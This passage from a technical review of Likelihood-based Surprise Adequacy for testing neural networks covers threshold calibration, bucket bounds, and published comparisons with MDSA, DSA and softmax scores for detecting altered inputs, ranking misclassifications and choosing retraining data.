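| 999 | 0.6% to 1.4% | 4.1% to 5.9% |
| 9,999 | 0.9% to 1.1% | 4.7% to 5.3% |

About 1,000 held-out inputs per class are enough for most purposes. With m held-out inputs in a class, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(m + 1), so a 1% threshold needs at least 99. The standard MNIST test set has about 1,000 images per class. The CIFAR-100 test set has only 100, and the ImageNet validation set has 50, so the smallest possible p-value for ImageNet is about 2%. Using all of these images for calibration would leave none for testing.

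A tester who needs more certainty can choose a stricter cut-off. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for the cut-off that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target with a chosen probability. With 99 held-out inputs, a tester who wants to be 90% sure that the rate is at most 5% can flag only inputs with p ≤ 0.02. To be equally sure of a rate of at most 1%, the tester needs at least 230 held-out inputs, and with 230 can flag only inputs that score above all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) instead compares ways to correct the p-values. Of the three corrections with finite-sample guarantees, a Monte Carlo method gives the tightest bounds.

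For small classes, the tester can subtract the class median from each held-out score, divide by the class interquartile range, and pool the results from all classes. A threshold set on the pooled scores gives the intended false-alarm rate on average over the classes, but for each class only if the score distributions have similar shapes across classes.

Unusual inputs in the calibration set make the threshold too high. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) notes that the theory usually assumes a clean set. Suppose that 5 of 999 held-out images are corrupted and have very high scores. If the target false-alarm rate is 1%, the actual rate falls to about 0.5%, and the detector misses more of the unusual inputs. The tester can find such images by looking through the highest-scoring held-out inputs, but should remove only those that clearly don't belong.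 Removing every high-scoring input would make rare but legitimate inputs trigger alarms.

Percentiles also create ties at the top of a ranking. Every input that scores above all m held-out inputs of its class gets the same p-value, 1/(m + 1), however extreme it is. The tester can break ties by the standardised score, the distance above the class median in interquartile ranges. Classes with more held-out inputs can reach smaller p-values, so their most extreme inputs would rank first. Using the same number of held-out inputs for each class prevents this.

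### How published work has divided the scale

In 2018, Kim and colleagues measured coverage by dividing the range from 0 to an upper bound they set by hand into 1,000 equal buckets and taking the share that the test set filled. The bound strongly affects the result. A test set that fills every bucket between 0 and 100 has 100% coverage with an upper bound of 100, but only 5% with an upper bound of 2,000.

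In 2023, Kim and colleagues added lower bounds and changed most of the upper bounds. For the same layers of the two driving networks, Dave-2's upper bound fell from 150 to 80, and Chauffeur's range of 0 to 5 became −70 to 0. Chauffeur's two ranges do not overlap, yet the standard test images reached a similar share of the buckets, 49% in 2018 and 47% in 2023, so the scores themselves had probably shifted. A change in the units or in the number of neurons kept would have this effect. A bound copied from a paper can therefore be useless even for the network it tested.

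The logistic regressions in the attack-detection experiments learned a cut-off from equal numbers of original and attacked images. A predicted probability of 50% is therefore right only if half of all inputs are attacked. If the real share is 1 in 100, the same score corresponds to a probability of 1%. The cut-off also depends on which attack was used to make the training examples. The reported AUCs do not depend on a cut-off, so they do not show how well a particular one would work.

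In a master's thesis inspired by LSA, *Analysis of CNN Computational Profile Likelihood on Adversarial Attacks and Affine Transformations*, Marhaba (2022) set thresholds in standard deviations of the score, which was computed from histograms instead of kernels. For each class and each neuron in the second-to-last layer, Marhaba divided the training activations into bins one standard deviation wide. An input's score is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the bins its activations fall into, which treats the neurons as independent.

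The thresholds lie 1.5, 2 or 3 standard deviations above the average score of the correctly classified training images in a class. (The printed formula divides by the standard deviation without subtracting the average, but the description and the results fit a threshold above the average.) Each class needed its own threshold because scores differed between classes. For one network trained on images of clothing, the median training score ranged from about 391 to 575 across the ten classes.

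Averaged over ten network designs, the thresholds flagged these shares of ordinary images:

| Threshold in standard deviations | Share expected for normally distributed scores | Training images flagged | Test images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.4% | 4.3% |

Under a normal distribution, about one image in 740 would be a false alarm at three standard deviations, but the actual rate on test images was about one in 23. The false-alarm rate estimated from the training images was also too low, by a factor of three, because a training image always adds to the count in its own bins, whereas a new image can fall into an empty bin, to which the method assigns a very low probability. Setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores of held-out images avoids both errors.

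Marhaba's main summary measure adds the flagged images to the correctly classified images that were not flagged. It does not penalize false alarms, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The separate figures are more useful. A threshold of three standard deviations flagged 74% of images attacked with FGSM, most of which were misclassified. It flagged 12% of images rotated by 12 degrees, but more than two-thirds of those flagged images were correctly classified. Flagging reduced the share of rotated images that were misclassified and unflagged only from 20.0% to 16.7%.

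### Sampling below the top of the ranking

The highest-scoring inputs may not be worth labelling. When Kim and colleagues inspected artificially altered road scenes, the images with higher LSA tended to be harder for people to recognise. If a person cannot tell where the road goes, there is no correct steering angle to compare with the network's output. But some high-scoring images were barely distorted and had only a brownish tinge that was rare in the training data. These images are useful tests because dust or evening light could produce the same tinge. A fixed upper limit on the score can therefore discard useful images along with unusable ones.

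Kim and colleagues' retraining experiments give some support for sampling widely. They drew 100 altered images at random from the lowest quarter of the score range, the lower half, the lower three-quarters or the whole range, and trained the networks further on them. In their 2023 results, the whole range did best in 39 of 66 combinations of network, score and type of alteration, compared with about 16 expected by chance. But the gains were small and followed no consistent pattern, and they warned against choosing retraining data by surprise alone.

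A tester can combine a quick inspection with random sampling:

1. Look through the 50 or so highest-ranked inputs without labelling them. Set aside irrelevant inputs and report any that come from a broken sensor or a preprocessing mistake.
2. Divide the remaining pool into bands by percentile, for example below the 90th, from the 90th to the 99th, and above the 99th.
3. Label a random sample from each band, and record the size of the band.
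4. Weight the failure rate in each band by its size to estimate the rate for the whole pool.

Suppose the three bands, from lowest to highest, contain 9,000, 900 and 100 inputs, and the tester labels 100 from each. If 1, 10 and 40 of these fail, the estimated failure rate is (90 + 90 + 40)/10,000, or 2.2%. Without the weights it would be 51/300, or 17%. The lowest band contains an estimated 90 failures, more than the 40 in the highest band, and a tester who labelled only the top of the ranking would miss all 90.

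### What to put in a test report

Because so many choices affect LSA, a score or a list of flagged inputs is hard to interpret or reproduce without the following details:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Layer | Its name, and how the program turned its output into a trace |
| Neurons | The number kept, the original number and the variance threshold |
| Bandwidth | The rule or multiplier, the software, and any repair of the covariance matrix |
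| Training traces | The number in each class, and how the tester drew any sample |
| Failed fits | The classes affected and the number of unscored inputs, which some software records as 0 |
| Calibration set | Its source, the number of inputs per predicted class, and any that the tester removed |
| Threshold | The target false-alarm rate, and the number of test inputs flagged |
| Selection | The bands, the number labelled in each, and the inputs set aside as irrelevant |
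| Training runs | The number of trained copies tested, and how much the results varied between them |

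## Checking whether high scores find failures

Researchers have evaluated LSA with three kinds of test. In a source-detection test, they mix ordinary inputs with altered ones and check whether the altered inputs score higher. In a failure-ranking test, they check whether the inputs the network gets wrong score higher than those it gets right. In a retraining test, they add selected inputs to the training data and measure how much the network improves.

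| Test | What the tester needs | Measure | Value for random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source detection | Ordinary and altered inputs, without labels | AUC for altered against ordinary inputs | 0.5 |
| Failure ranking | Labelled test inputs | APFD, or AUC for wrong against right answers | 50%, or 0.5 |
| Retraining | A pool to choose from and a separate labelled test set | Accuracy gained over a random choice of the same size | 0 |

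The softmax score and MDSA are also important baselines in all three tests. A classifier's softmax score takes almost no extra computation, so LSA has to beat it to justify collecting hidden activations. MDSA uses the same activations without the kernels, so the kernel density estimate is justified only if LSA beats MDSA too.

### Telling altered inputs from ordinary ones

The 2021 experiment by Weiss and colleagues with 100 trained copies of one MNIST network was a source-detection test. It included realistic corruptions as well as FGSM attacks.

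| Score and altered images | Mean AUC | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA, adversarial | 0.924 | 0.014 | 0.882 | 0.963 |
| LSA, corrupted | 0.779 | 0.008 | 0.758 | 0.795 |
| DSA, adversarial | 0.971 | 0.008 | – | 0.988 |
| DSA, corrupted | 0.835 | 0.003 | 0.828 | 0.842 |

(The table leaves out one value because the paper prints a minimum of 0.046, which is impossible given the other figures.)

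LSA clearly detects both kinds of alteration but is weaker on the realistic kind. DSA does better on both, and for corrupted images, DSA's worst result among the 100 copies is higher than LSA's best. The experiment did not include a softmax score or MDSA, so it does not show whether the kernels or even the hidden activations were needed.

The 100 copies differ only in the randomness of training, such as the initial weights, so a tester who trains one network gets one draw from this distribution. The usual error estimate for an AUC leaves out this variation because it covers only the choice of test images. With 10,000 images of each kind, that error is about 0.002 for an AUC of 0.92, a seventh of the standard deviation between copies.

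This variation can change which of two versions of LSA scores higher. Suppose one version has a true average AUC 0.02 higher than another, and a tester measures each on a different copy of the network. If both vary as in the 2021 experiment, the worse version will score higher about one time in six. Measuring both on the same copy removes some of this noise. Averaging over ten copies reduces the standard deviation from 0.014 to about 0.004, and Weiss and colleagues recommend computing LSA on several trained copies for this reason. But if the tester will deploy one particular copy, that copy's AUC matters more than the average.

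Good detection of standard attacks does not provide security, because an attacker who knows about a detector of this kind can defeat it.

### Why a familiar input can still be misclassified

A network can fail because an input is unlike anything in the training data, or because two classes look alike, in which case the difficult inputs may closely resemble the training data. In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) argue that mistakes come mostly from overlapping or neighbouring classes, and that testers should therefore look near the boundaries between classes.

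An example with one neuron shows how LSA handles such inputs. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common and that the neuron's activations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for cats and on 2 for dogs. The network answers "cat" for any activation below 1. If the training set is large enough for an accurate density, the inputs that the network classifies as cats get these scores:

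| Activation | LSA | Chance that the input is really a dog |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 4.04 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.79 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 35% |

LSA scores the input at −2.5 higher than the one at 0.7, which is the wrong order for finding failures. The input at −2.5 is a rare cat, but it is so far from the dogs that the network is almost certainly right. The input at 0.7 lies where cats and dogs overlap, so inputs like it are common and get a low score, even though the network is more likely to misclassify them. A softmax score based on accurate class probabilities would reverse the order.

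LSA can still find the other kind of failure. If an input shows an animal that was absent from the training data, the network may give a confident answer even though the input's activation trace lies far from all the training traces.

### Ranking the inputs that the network gets wrong

Kim and colleagues tested whether classifiers make more mistakes on inputs with higher LSA. In 2023, they sorted the test images by LSA and measured accuracy on increasingly large sets, starting with either the lowest or the highest scores. Accuracy fell as they added higher-scoring images, including on ImageNet. They had found the same trend on smaller datasets in 2018. They compared the curves with results for randomly ordered images, but not with results for images sorted by a softmax score.

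The curve can fall even if LSA ranks failures only slightly above correct answers. Suppose a network gets 7.7% of 10,000 images wrong and LSA has an AUC of 0.60 for separating wrong answers from right ones. If the scores are roughly normal, the 1,000 highest-scoring images will contain about 130 failures, compared with about 77 in a random 1,000. With an AUC of 0.93, they would contain about 520.

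These two AUCs are close to what Ma and colleagues' 2019 results imply for LSA and a softmax score. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and computed LSA on the last hidden layer. They measured how well each score tracked misclassification with the Kendall correlation, which compares the order of every pair of images. The correlation for LSA was 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on Fashion-MNIST. For the largest class probability, it was 0.32 and 0.31.

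Both sets of correlations look low because the networks made few mistakes. If 7.7% of the answers are wrong, even a perfect ranking reaches a Kendall correlation of only about 0.38. Converting the correlations to AUCs corrects for this, and shows that the softmax score ranks the inputs well while LSA ranks them only weakly.

Ma and colleagues may have underestimated how well the surprise scores perform. Their formula for LSA pools all the classes, and their formula for DSA differs from the original. DSA did hardly better than chance in their CIFAR-10 results, although it has done well elsewhere.

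The 2022 study by Weiss and Tonella is a stronger test. They fitted LSA separately for each class and trained 100 networks for each of four datasets. Three contain images, and the fourth, IMDB, contains film reviews that a transformer classifies as positive or negative. The softmax score they used, DeepGini, is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. It is 0.18 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.50 if both are 0.5. The table gives the average APFD on the ordinary test sets, along with the best possible value, calculated from the networks' accuracy.

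| Dataset | LSA | MDSA | DSA | DeepGini | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.5% | 89.9% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 61.0% | 64.3% | 76.7% | 86.4% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.8% | 56.1% | 61.2% | 70.9% | 84.6% |
| IMDB | 55.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 73.5% | 91.9% |

LSA ranks failures well on MNIST, but its ranking is no better than random on CIFAR-10. DeepGini beats LSA by 11 to 25 percentage points. Using 1 minus the largest class probability gives almost identical results to DeepGini, so the advantage does not depend on DeepGini's formula. Weiss and Tonella compared all 39 of their ranking methods in pairs over the 100 runs, and the advantage of the softmax scores over the surprise scores remained highly significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

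Because the best possible values differ, the APFDs for different datasets are hard to compare. If r is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong, then

AUC = (APFD − r/2) / (1 − r)

This formula puts the 2019 and 2022 results on the same scale:

| Dataset and year | LSA | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2022 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2019 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2022 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
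| CIFAR-10, 2019 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 2022 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| IMDB, 2022 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The two results for Fashion-MNIST agree closely, although different teams obtained them with different networks and programs, so a mistake in one program is less likely to explain LSA's weakness. Both scores did worse on CIFAR-10 in 2022 than in 2019, perhaps because the 2022 networks were less accurate (69% compared with 92%).

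A better layer might narrow the gap, since the MNIST traces of Weiss and Tonella had 1,600 numbers, far more than a kernel density estimate can handle accurately. But MDSA also did better than LSA on all four ordinary test sets and all four that included corrupted inputs, by margins ranging from almost nothing to 10 percentage points. Nothing in this study suggests that the kernels helped.

In their 2021 review, Weiss and colleagues note that new methods outperformed surprise scores in seven papers that used them as a baseline. Such comparisons are weak evidence, since researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. Weiss and Tonella, by contrast, were replicating other researchers' work.

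*Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) describes LSA but tests only DSA, because LSA takes more computation and has more settings to tune. On four models that classify digits, DSA achieved between 87.1% and 94.3% of the ideal ranking's result, and a softmax score achieved between 87.9% and 94.8%. These percentages are not comparable with the APFD values from 2022. They show that a surprise score can come close to a softmax score, but not that LSA can.

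### When most of the unfamiliar inputs are easy

Weiss and Tonella also ranked test sets in which half the inputs were corrupted. On MNIST, LSA's APFD fell from 87.5% to 65.1%. The reported accuracies imply that the networks still classified about 88% of the corrupted digits correctly, so many inputs with high scores were unusual but easy to classify.

A perfect source detector would rank every corrupted input above every ordinary one. If we assume that it orders the inputs within each half randomly, we can calculate how well it would do.

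| Dataset, half corrupted | LSA | Perfect source detector | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 65.1% | 72% | 87.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 64.3% | 66% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.3% | 53% | 68.9% |
| IMDB | 56.1% | 54% | 68.9% |

Even perfect detection of the corrupted inputs would rank failures worse than DeepGini on every dataset. A high AUC in a source-detection test is therefore a poor guide to how many failures a tester will find. On CIFAR-10, corruption lowered accuracy only from about 69% to 60%, so knowing which images were corrupted would hardly help find failures.

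### Do the test sets favour softmax scores?

Adversarial examples can make softmax scores look better at finding failures than they are. Many attacks stop changing an image once a wrong class becomes the most probable. The correct class often still has a high probability, so the softmax score shows uncertainty. Weiss and Tonella used corrupted inputs to avoid giving softmax scores this advantage. DeepGini's APFD was above 98% on a set with attacked MNIST images in its original study, about 10 percentage points higher than on Weiss and Tonella's corrupted set.

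Ma and colleagues' 2019 results show the same effect. When they added attacked images to the CIFAR-10 test set, the softmax score's AUC for misclassification rose from 0.93 to about 0.97, while LSA's stayed at or just below 0.60. These AUCs are again converted from Kendall correlations, on the assumption that the network misclassified all the attacked images. Ma and colleagues concluded that attacked images are too easy a test for methods of selecting inputs.

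This objection applies to studies that rely on attacked images, but it does not explain LSA's weakness on ordinary or corrupted inputs. Also, not all attacks favour softmax scores. BIM-B keeps altering an image after the network's answer has changed, which can make the network very confident in the wrong class. The softmax score is then low, while LSA may be very high because the trace lies far outside the training data. A tester who expects confident mistakes on strange inputs therefore has a reason to use LSA alongside a softmax score, though these studies did not measure how many extra failures the combination finds.

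These failure-ranking results date from 2019 to 2023, and the only transformer they cover is the film-review classifier. They are a poor guide to language models that write whole answers, because those models do not choose from a fixed list of classes.

### Retraining on high-scoring inputs

Kim and colleagues point out that LSA measures novelty, not error, and in 2023 they called detecting unfamiliar inputs its main strength. So LSA might seem more useful for retraining than for ranking failures.

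Weiss and Tonella tested this in 2022. They split each test set in two, ranked one part with each score, added the highest-ranked inputs to the training data and retrained the network. They then measured accuracy on the other part. The table gives their results for the half-corrupted sets. The last three columns show how many percentage points more accuracy the network gained with each score than with the same number of inputs chosen at random.

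| Dataset | Accuracy before | Gain from random choice | LSA | MDSA | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.68% | 1.84 | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.17% | 3.03 | +0.78 | +0.64 | +1.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.74% | 0.92 | +0.23 | +0.36 | +0.57 |
| IMDB | 80.28% | 1.17 | +0.20 | +0.47 | +0.37 |

Choosing inputs by LSA helped on all four datasets, but most of the improvement came from adding any corrupted inputs. On average, adding randomly chosen corrupted inputs raised accuracy by 1.74 points, and choosing them by LSA added another 0.33. With only ordinary inputs, LSA's advantage over random choice ranged from −0.10 to +0.23 points. Weiss and Tonella found that differences between methods were mostly small compared with the random variation between training runs.

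Novelty seems to matter more for choosing training data than for ranking failures. On CIFAR-10, LSA was no better than chance at finding failures, but it chose slightly better training data than random selection did. DSA was statistically indistinguishable from the simple softmax scores in this test. On the half-corrupted film reviews, DSA and MDSA beat DeepGini, but LSA did not.

A 2019 experiment by Ma and colleagues was less favourable to LSA and DSA. They started with 10,000 random training images and repeatedly added the 5,000 highest-scoring images from the remaining data. After three rounds on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy had risen by about 2.2 points with the uncertainty scores and about 1.5 with LSA, DSA or random choice. On CIFAR-10, the gains were about 8 and 7 points respectively.

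Kim and colleagues reported much larger gains in 2023, but their experiment had a different design:

| | Ma and colleagues' design, 2019 | Weiss and Tonella's design, 2022 | Kim and colleagues' design, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs added | Highest-scoring, 5,000 per round | Highest-scoring tenth or fifth of a pool | 100 at random from one of four score ranges |
| Accuracy measured on | Ordinary images | Ordinary and corrupted inputs | Attacked images |
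| Comparison | Random choice | Random choice | The network before retraining, and the other ranges |

For example, accuracy on MNIST images attacked by BIM-A rose from 0.87% to about 96% after retraining on 100 such images. The increase was the same whether those images came from the lowest quarter of the LSA range or from the whole range. Retraining on attacked images helped, but choosing them by LSA made no visible difference.

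Across the 19 combinations of classifier and attack, retraining on images from the whole range of scores gave an average accuracy 1.1 points higher than retraining on images from the lowest quarter. The difference ranged from −6.5 to +9.5 points. Kim and colleagues did not test retraining on only high-scoring images. Drawing from the whole range is also close to choosing at random if most attacked images fall within it. The experiment therefore suggests that testers should not restrict retraining to unsurprising images, but it cannot show that the most surprising images work better than randomly chosen ones.

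In 2018 the same researchers had concluded more confidently that surprise could guide retraining. In 2023 they partly withdrew that claim, warning that other inputs may improve the network more than the most surprising ones do.

### Networks that predict a number

A network that predicts a steering angle has no class probabilities for a softmax score and no second class for DSA, so neither method can be used. LSA and MDSA need only activations, so both still work. This is the best practical argument for LSA, but it applies equally to MDSA.

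The evidence for steering is thin. Kim and colleagues inspected altered road images by eye but did not report whether the steering error rose with LSA. They did measure retraining on one of their two driving networks, Dave-2. The figures are mean squared errors in the steering angle on altered road images:

| Alteration | Before retraining | 100 images from the lowest quarter of LSA | 100 images from the whole range |
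|---|---|---|---|
| One black rectangle | 0.152 | 0.071 | 0.059 |
| Several black rectangles | 0.129 | 0.065 | 0.060 |
| Changed lighting | 0.249 | 0.076 | 0.060 |

Retraining on low-scoring images removed half or more of the error. Using images from the whole range of scores lowered the remaining error by a further 8% to 21%. This pattern is more consistent than the one for the classifiers, but the comparison again did not include retraining on only high-scoring images. MDSA gave similar results.

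Another option for such networks is Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much a network's answers vary over repeated runs with random neurons switched off. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* applied it in 2019 to two networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from simulated camera images. With 100 runs per image, the rankings reached 86% and 78% of the ideal result, compared with just over 50% for random order. The study did not test a surprise score on these networks, so it is unclear whether LSA would have done better. Dropout needs many runs per test input, whereas LSA needs one run and a stored set of training traces.

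### Testing LSA on your own network

Because the results vary so much between datasets, a tester should measure LSA's value before relying on it:

1. Label a random sample of a few hundred inputs from the pool. For a network that predicts a number, count an error above a fixed tolerance as a failure.
2. Compute the AUC for failures with LSA, MDSA and, for a classifier, 1 minus the largest class probability. With 300 labels and 30 failures, the standard error is about 0.06 for an AUC of 0.6 and 0.04 for one of 0.9, which is precise enough to reveal gaps as large as those published.
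3. Look separately at the inputs on which the classifier is very confident. If LSA ranks the failures among them highly, it adds information that the softmax score lacks. This step may need more labels, because confident failures are rare.
4. Before using LSA to choose training data, retrain several times with its choices and several times with equally many random inputs. A single run of each cannot reliably detect a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point.
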